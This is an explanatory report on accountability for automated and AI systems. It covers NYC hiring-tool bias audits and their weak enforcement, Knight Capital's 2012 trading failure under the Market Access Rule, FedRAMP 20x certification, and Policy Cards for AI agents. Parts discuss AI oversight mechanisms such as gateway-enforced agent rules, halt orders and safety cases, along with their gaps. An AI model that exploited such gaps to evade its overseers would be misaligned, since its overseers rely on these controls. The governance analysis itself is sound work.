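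Documents also establish who should have acted. A log can show that account 0418 approved a refund, but the accountability framework in Article 17 is supposed to show who was responsible for reviewing the refund rules and who could have stopped the agent.

People can contest a decision only if they learn enough about it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person significantly and adversely affected by a high-risk system's output the right to an explanation from the deployer, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires less. Employers will have to disclose the tool, its purpose and the data it uses. The legislature dropped the earlier drafts' requirement to state the core reasons for an adverse decision, so rejected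 applicants may not learn what counted against them.

Finally, people can use a document to question the encoded rule itself. In 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, government lawyers advised in writing that averaging people's annual income might not be consistent with the legislation. Officials went ahead anyway, so the advice did not protect anyone at the time, but the royal commission later used it to establish who had received the warning.

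### 391 employers and 18 audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to govern AI through published documents. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers have had to meet three conditions since July 2023 to use an automated hiring or promotion tool: the tool must have had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and candidates must receive notice.

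Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor divides the selection rate of each sex and ethnic group by that of the most selected group, the same kind of ratio that came to 0.70 in the earlier example of job interviews. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues say the same study found 13 unique reports. That number is probably lower because some employers had posted the same report.

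The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a person. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how their recruiters work, and an outsider cannot tell which one. Some employers may have had no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by e-mail. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

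Employers with poor results have a financial incentive not to publish them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuous violation. A published ratio of 0.50 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96 percent of the 386 ratios in the 13 reports exceeded 0.80. The tools may treat groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The published reports cannot show which explanation is correct.

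### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues then examined the quality of the audits. They collected all they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. These came from only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, though an industry report found that more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Not all of that software would fall under the law.

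Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity, and the audits leave them out of the ratios. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.84 |
| Applicants who did not | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.50 |
| All applicants | 80 of 150 | 57 of 150 | 0.71 |

The audit would publish 0.84, above the usual threshold of 0.80, although the true figure is below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found that this could be true of many of the audited tools, but they could not show it for any particular tool because nobody has the missing data.

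Pooling data from several employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose two employers use the same tool and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The first selects 50 men and 50 women, and the second selects 50 men and 30 women. The second employer's ratio is 0.60, but an audit of the combined data would report 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how audits had combined their data.

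They also criticise audits that used test data, and measures that don't match how employers use the tools. For a tool that scores candidates, the law's measure is how many people in each group score above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, two groups could do equally well by that measure while one of them gets almost all the interviews.

The team spent hundreds of hours just finding the reports, because the city keeps no central collection and employers post them in different places. Some employers or auditors overwrote earlier audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report vanished before the researchers could verify its data, so they had to exclude it. Among other improvements, they recommend a public archive of dated copies, which would be a fairly cheap remedy.

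### Two complaints in two years

The city department responsible for Local Law 144 relied mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review in December 2025 of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about automated hiring tools in that time.

A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when applicants can't tell whether a tool rejected them. Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the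 employer.

The department had reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. The companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the department's review covered only employers that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had posted no audit.

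Part of the explanation is a lack of expertise. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The city's technology office was available to help, but the Comptroller found that the department had rarely consulted it.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. The department promised better handling of complaints, stronger reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations already identified. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but their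 main figures match DLA Piper's.

The outlook has changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, and a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A May 2026 bill would create a separate office with its own complaint portal, and the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

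The commissioner can subpoena documents, which could settle whether the law covers an employer's tool. But the law would still not cover a tool that an employer gives slightly less weight than another criterion, even if the city hired more inspectors.

### Copied working papers

The New York audits were often incomplete, but auditors can also fabricate records of work they never did. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the accounting firm BF Borgers with failures affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to the Commission, staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million in penalties and accepted a permanent ban on practising before the Commission.

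The case concerned company accounts, which an auditor can check against bank balances and invoices. Written assessments of AI systems may be easier to fake, because a paragraph about "appropriate human oversight" fits almost any system. The protections for logs would not have helped in this case, because a hash chain preserves a working paper whether or not it is true.

A regulator can look for signs of copying by comparing an auditor's reports on different clients. Shared wording proves little, since honest auditors also use templates, but identical test results for two different systems would need an explanation. A better check is to pick a few results from the report and ask the auditor to reproduce them from the original data.

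### Whether audits change anything

Some critics regard compliance documents as a formality that protects the company and changes little else, and there is evidence for this view. In 2011, Lauren Edelman and colleagues examined more than a thousand US federal court opinions on employment discrimination and found that judges had increasingly treated the existence of policies and grievance procedures as a sign of fair treatment, without examining whether they worked. Connecticut's new law could lead to the same mistake, because it lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing, and a court could credit a company for having run tests without examining them.

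Well-designed audits can change behaviour. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and implausibly many readings were just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. Auditors in that group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

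Random assignment makes the experiment strong evidence, though smoke is easier to measure than fairness. The usual audit system in the experiment resembles the one under Local Law 144, which requires an independent auditor but lets the employer choose and pay that auditor. Self-assessment of hiring tools under the AI Act gives the provider even more control over the result.

For AI, the best-known case is an audit that no law required. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the companies had released new versions, and added two companies that the first audit had not named:

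| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. They may have been working on improvements already, and both audits used the same set of photographs, so the companies could have tuned their programs to those photographs. But the two companies that had not faced the publicity still had high error rates, which suggests that the audit made a difference.

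In both of these cases the auditors measured the system itself and didn't depend on the company for their fee. An internal assessment may have neither advantage, but it can still matter if it reaches someone with the power to act. For example, Anthropic's review of its own test transcripts led it to require outside checks that test environments are offline. An organisation can judge its assessments partly by their consequences. If none of the last 50 changed a rule, delayed a launch or stopped a project, it should find out whether anyone who could do those things has read them.

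## Regimes that require both automatic checks and records

A regulator can make someone with power read an assessment by requiring that person to sign it. US securities law requires brokers to have trading controls and requires a signed assessment of those controls.

### The Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders straight to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) and the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) set out what it requires:

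- *Automatic controls.* They must prevent orders that would take a customer or the firm over credit or capital limits set beforehand. They must also prevent orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or their resemblance to earlier orders.
- *Documents.* The firm must keep a written description of its controls and a copy of its supervisory procedures.
- *Review.* At least once a year, the firm must review how well the controls work, following written procedures, and document the result.
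- *Certification.* Every year, the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry's self-regulatory body, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certificate.

The rule contains no dollar figures. It leaves each firm to decide which limits are "appropriate" and which controls are "reasonably designed", and the firm's program then enforces the limits the firm has chosen.

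### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned, and the SEC traced the fault back nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
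2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and didn't test Power Peg again.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it went on sending orders after the customers' orders were complete.

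The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight did have automatic controls, but they tested orders before they entered the router and not after they left it. A comparison of the two would have caught the error:

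shares traded or still on offer for an order ≤ shares in the order

This is a history-dependent rule, because each small order looks normal without the total. Another control limited order prices to within 9.5 percent of the market, but it didn't apply to these orders, which arrived before the market opened.

The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to order entry, so exceeding it did not stop new orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the router almost at once.

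The firm relied instead on staff watching a screen that showed positions after the trades. The screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". As at Citigroup ten years later, the warnings didn't stop anything. Technicians then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

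### What Knight's records missed

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by then, and the firm had produced the documents. Before the rule took effect, compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't ask what would happen if the router failed. The written description left out important trading groups, and reviewers had to correct it before they could evaluate anything. Staff also disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only note that it existed.

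In October 2011, Knight lost almost $7.5 million after a trading desk went on using test data when the market opened. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012. It said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have said that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive hadn't noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight was in compliance. Their signatures showed who was responsible but added little evidence about the router, because the reviews behind them had never covered it.

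Better wording would not have prevented the loss, because Knight installed the faulty code four months after the certificate. Annual review is too slow for software that changes every week. Knight had neither a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation nor an automatic check on the router's output. According to the SEC, the procedure could have averted the incident. The automatic check would have limited the damage even without the procedure.

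Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) describes the case as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3 percent of the trading loss, so other firms probably learned more from the loss. The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls, including whether firm-wide limits were connected to order entry.

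### FedRAMP 20x

Knight's written description was wrong partly because people had to compile it by hand from systems they didn't fully understand. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the security of cloud services that federal agencies use, is trying to draw more of the record directly from the systems.

FedRAMP's older route, called Rev5, relies mainly on reviewing paperwork at one point in time. FedRAMP (2025) says it was in crisis in late 2024. Final authorisation took more than a year, and little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

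The new route, FedRAMP 20x, measures a service against *Key Security Indicators*, which are outcomes such as restricting network traffic, logging changes and replacing passwords with safer logins. The provider writes programs that test these outcomes repeatedly. For the login indicator, one program could read the settings of the login system and another could try to log in with a password. The rules that FedRAMP (2026) released in June ask for more of this at each higher class of certification:

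| Class | Automated methods for each indicator | New independent assessment before applying |
|---|---|---|
| A (entry level) | Optional | Optional, but the provider needs a recent assessment under another security framework |
| B | At least one recommended | Required |
| C | At least two required | Required |
| D (highest) | At least four required | Required |

Providers submit much of the evidence as structured data files that programs can read. The provider must have verified the whole package within the previous seven days, and an independent assessment must be no more than three months old. The provider remains accountable for the package even if an outside firm supplied the information.

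These programs test the state of a service but don't check each action before it happens, so FedRAMP 20x is mostly policy-as-code without runtime enforcement, like the shop's nightly check of its refunds. Two methods that read the same wrong setting will agree, and neither detects a weakness that no indicator covers. FedRAMP has therefore gone too far in describing a 20x package as one that "always accurately reflects the service's current status".

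### FedRAMP's results by November 2026

FedRAMP tested the approach in two pilots before opening it to all providers. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete packages between May and August 2025, with the first authorisations in late July. Demand exceeded expectations, and staff finished reviewing only 13 packages during the pilot. The second pilot used the stricter requirements of the middle security level and drew 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP authorised at most three of these providers in March and six more by late April.

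The first full Class C certification went to the AI search company Perplexity, as Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported on 3 November. At that point the figures were:

| Class | Full certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Not reported |
| B | 0 | 12, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | 1 (Perplexity) | About 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT |
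| D | 0 | Not reported |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. Automated methods are optional in Class A, so only one of the eight full certifications had to meet the requirement for automated checks that sets 20x apart. The pilots are better evidence that providers can build such checks. FedRAMP has listed pilot certifications separately since 21 October.

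The figures show that providers are interested and that some reviews were quick, but not whether services certified this way suffer fewer breaches. Will quotes FedRAMP's statement that agencies already use the pilot products widely and its admission that it lacks the data to demonstrate this. The certificate covers security, not the accuracy of Perplexity's answers.

According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory for everyone, including providers with Rev5 certificates, on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. The requirements for Class D are still at the pilot stage.

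### What FedRAMP's assessors still have to judge

The provider writes the tests of its own service, so someone else has to decide whether they test the right thing. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) gives this work to independent assessors, who must confirm that the security measures match their description and achieve the intended outcome. They must examine the measures directly, including the code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots. The rules also recommend that they question the provider's experts and test the answers through independent research. A provider needs a new independent assessment at least once a year. The cybersecurity firm 360 Advanced (2026) did the assessment for the first full Class C certification.

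How much testing is enough remains unsettled. In the second pilot, FedRAMP found that assessors were unsure how deep their tests should go and how much they should cover. Reviews went faster when the provider had defined what counted as a failure and the assessor had reviewed the test code. Defining failure matters because a test without a clear failure condition may report success whatever the state of the service.

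Procedural duties also fit poorly among the indicators. FedRAMP at first included ten of its own requirements there, such as reporting incidents and notifying customers of significant changes. Participants found this confusing, and FedRAMP has since moved them into its ordinary rules.

A regulator can still test compliance with some of these duties directly. In late 2025, FedRAMP's messages about an emergency security directive failed to reach providers because of poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. A file listing each provider's contact address would have looked complete despite this problem. FedRAMP (2026) now requires providers to receive and answer its messages, and sends test messages to check that they do.

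### Policy Cards

FedRAMP's structured files describe a service but don't control it. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that would both describe and control an AI agent. A Policy Card states in a fixed format what an agent may do, what evidence it must record, who reviews it and which legal requirements each part addresses. An auditor can read the card as a declaration, and an enforcement point can apply it as a set of rules. Using one file for both purposes makes the written policy and the running policy less likely to diverge.

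The paper's main example is a bank's payments agent. Three of its rules, slightly shortened, are:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | Identity check passed, risk score below 0.70, trusted device, no sanctions match, known payee, and an amount of at most 2,000 |
| Escalate | Risk score of 0.70 or more, or a new payee and an amount of at least 1,000, or an untrusted device, or a suspicious location, or a possible sanctions match |
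| Deny | Identity check failed, or a sanctions match, or a suspected money-laundering account, or signs of tampering |

The card also lists the fields to log, sets a 90-day retention period for the logs and requires a review every 14 days. It sets targets, such as handling 95 percent of escalated payments on time. Compliance staff write the card, and engineers must make the agent follow it. Before deployment, the organisation records the card's version and hash. Testers can later run invented payments against the same file that governs the real ones.

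The three rules have gaps and an overlap. A low-risk payment of 5,000 to a known payee matches none of them, and neither does a payment of 500 to a new payee. A payment of 100 to a known payee from a suspicious location matches both "allow" and "escalate". The bank would need a default for the first two payments and an order of precedence for the third. A solver could find such cases automatically if someone translated the card into a language such as Cedar, which Mavračić lists as future work.

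A validation program checks each card, mainly for errors of form. For example, it requires at least one label linking the card to each of three frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't check whether the labels are accurate. It also requires logs to be kept at least as long as the interval between reviews. The bank's card has AI Act labels and passes this test, because it specifies 90 days for logs and 14 days between reviews. If the agent counted as a high-risk system, the Act would require logs to be kept for at least six months.

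The card's target also allows violations in 1 percent of payments, which is odd because an enforcement point that applied the rules to every payment should let none through. The target makes more sense if the bank expects some payments to bypass the check or some of the facts it relies on to be wrong. Three kinds of violation, including a transfer to a sanctioned party, trigger an immediate review however rare they are.

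The paper also describes agents that would read and enforce their own cards. If an agent only receives the card as text, the card is a well-organised prompt with the same weaknesses as any other prompt. In the stronger version of the proposal, a gateway or other outside software applies the card. The benefits are reasonable to expect, but the paper offers only examples for banking, health care and defence, and no results from a live system.

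### Singapore's framework and OpenAI's halt order

Governments have so far mostly described what a combination of automatic checks and records should achieve and left organisations to work out how. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and access in advance, make particular people accountable, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and inform the people who use it. Compliance is voluntary, so a company that writes an incomplete description of its controls faces no penalty under the framework itself, whereas Knight was penalised.

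OpenAI combines documents and controls when developing its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Separately, while models are running, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

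The halt limits harm but doesn't check each action beforehand. At Knight's average rate of about 1,500 trades a second, some 52,000 more trades could have gone through in 35 seconds. That is far fewer than 4 million, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. Knight's staff spent most of their 45 minutes trying to identify the problem while the router kept trading, and the SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. If a safety case names the observations that would prove it wrong, staff can treat any of them as grounds for a halt.

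### One duty from the law to the annual report

Suppose a broker uses an AI agent that proposes share orders, and has to comply with the part of the Market Access Rule on capital limits. The broker could trace that duty through its organisation like this:

| Link | What the broker has | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Rule 15c3-5(c)(1)(i): prevent orders that exceed a capital limit set in advance | The broker picks a limit too high to protect it |
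| Owner | The head of trading risk, by name | The person leaves and nobody takes over |
| Encoded rule | Rule CAP-01, version 4: refuse any order that would take the firm's exposure above $50 million | The formula leaves out part of the exposure |
| Test | Orders just below and just above the limit, on every server, after every change | The test skips a server |
| Decision log | The order, the exposure, the rule version and the verdict | Orders that take another route leave no entry |
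| Periodic report | The annual review and the chief executive's certificate | The certificate vouches for "processes" |

Several of these breaks happened at Knight, including a subtle one in the encoded rule. Knight's position limits counted the shares it already held but not its outstanding orders. Suppose the broker makes the same mistake. It holds positions worth $44 million, has orders worth $4 million waiting at the exchange, and the agent proposes another for $3 million:

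with outstanding orders: 44 + 4 + 3 = 51, so the engine refuses

without them: 44 + 3 = 47, so the engine allows

Neither a replay of the decision nor a test based on the formula would reveal the error. To find it, someone has to compare the formula with the law's purpose, which is to stop the firm from taking on more risk than it can bear.

The links also operate at different frequencies. The agent may propose thousands of orders a day, engineers may change the code every week, and the chief executive signs once a year. If the broker copied the 90-day log period from the bank's Policy Card, a reviewer in March could not replay an order from the previous June. The card's validator would catch this if the card listed the annual review, because it rejects any log period shorter than the review interval. Whenever the code changes, the broker should also repeat the tests and have a second person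 confirm the installation before the new version handles real orders.

A program can check much of the trace's structure, such as whether each duty has an owner, a rule, a recent test and a place in the report, but it cannot check whether $50 million is a sensible limit or whether the owner has the authority to stop trading.

Where a reviewer starts also matters. Knight's compliance staff started from the firm's existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. This approach can expose a broken control or a rule that no longer has a legal basis, but it won't reveal a legal duty that has no control. A reviewer who started from the law would have asked which control stopped the router from sending duplicate orders and found that Knight had no such control.
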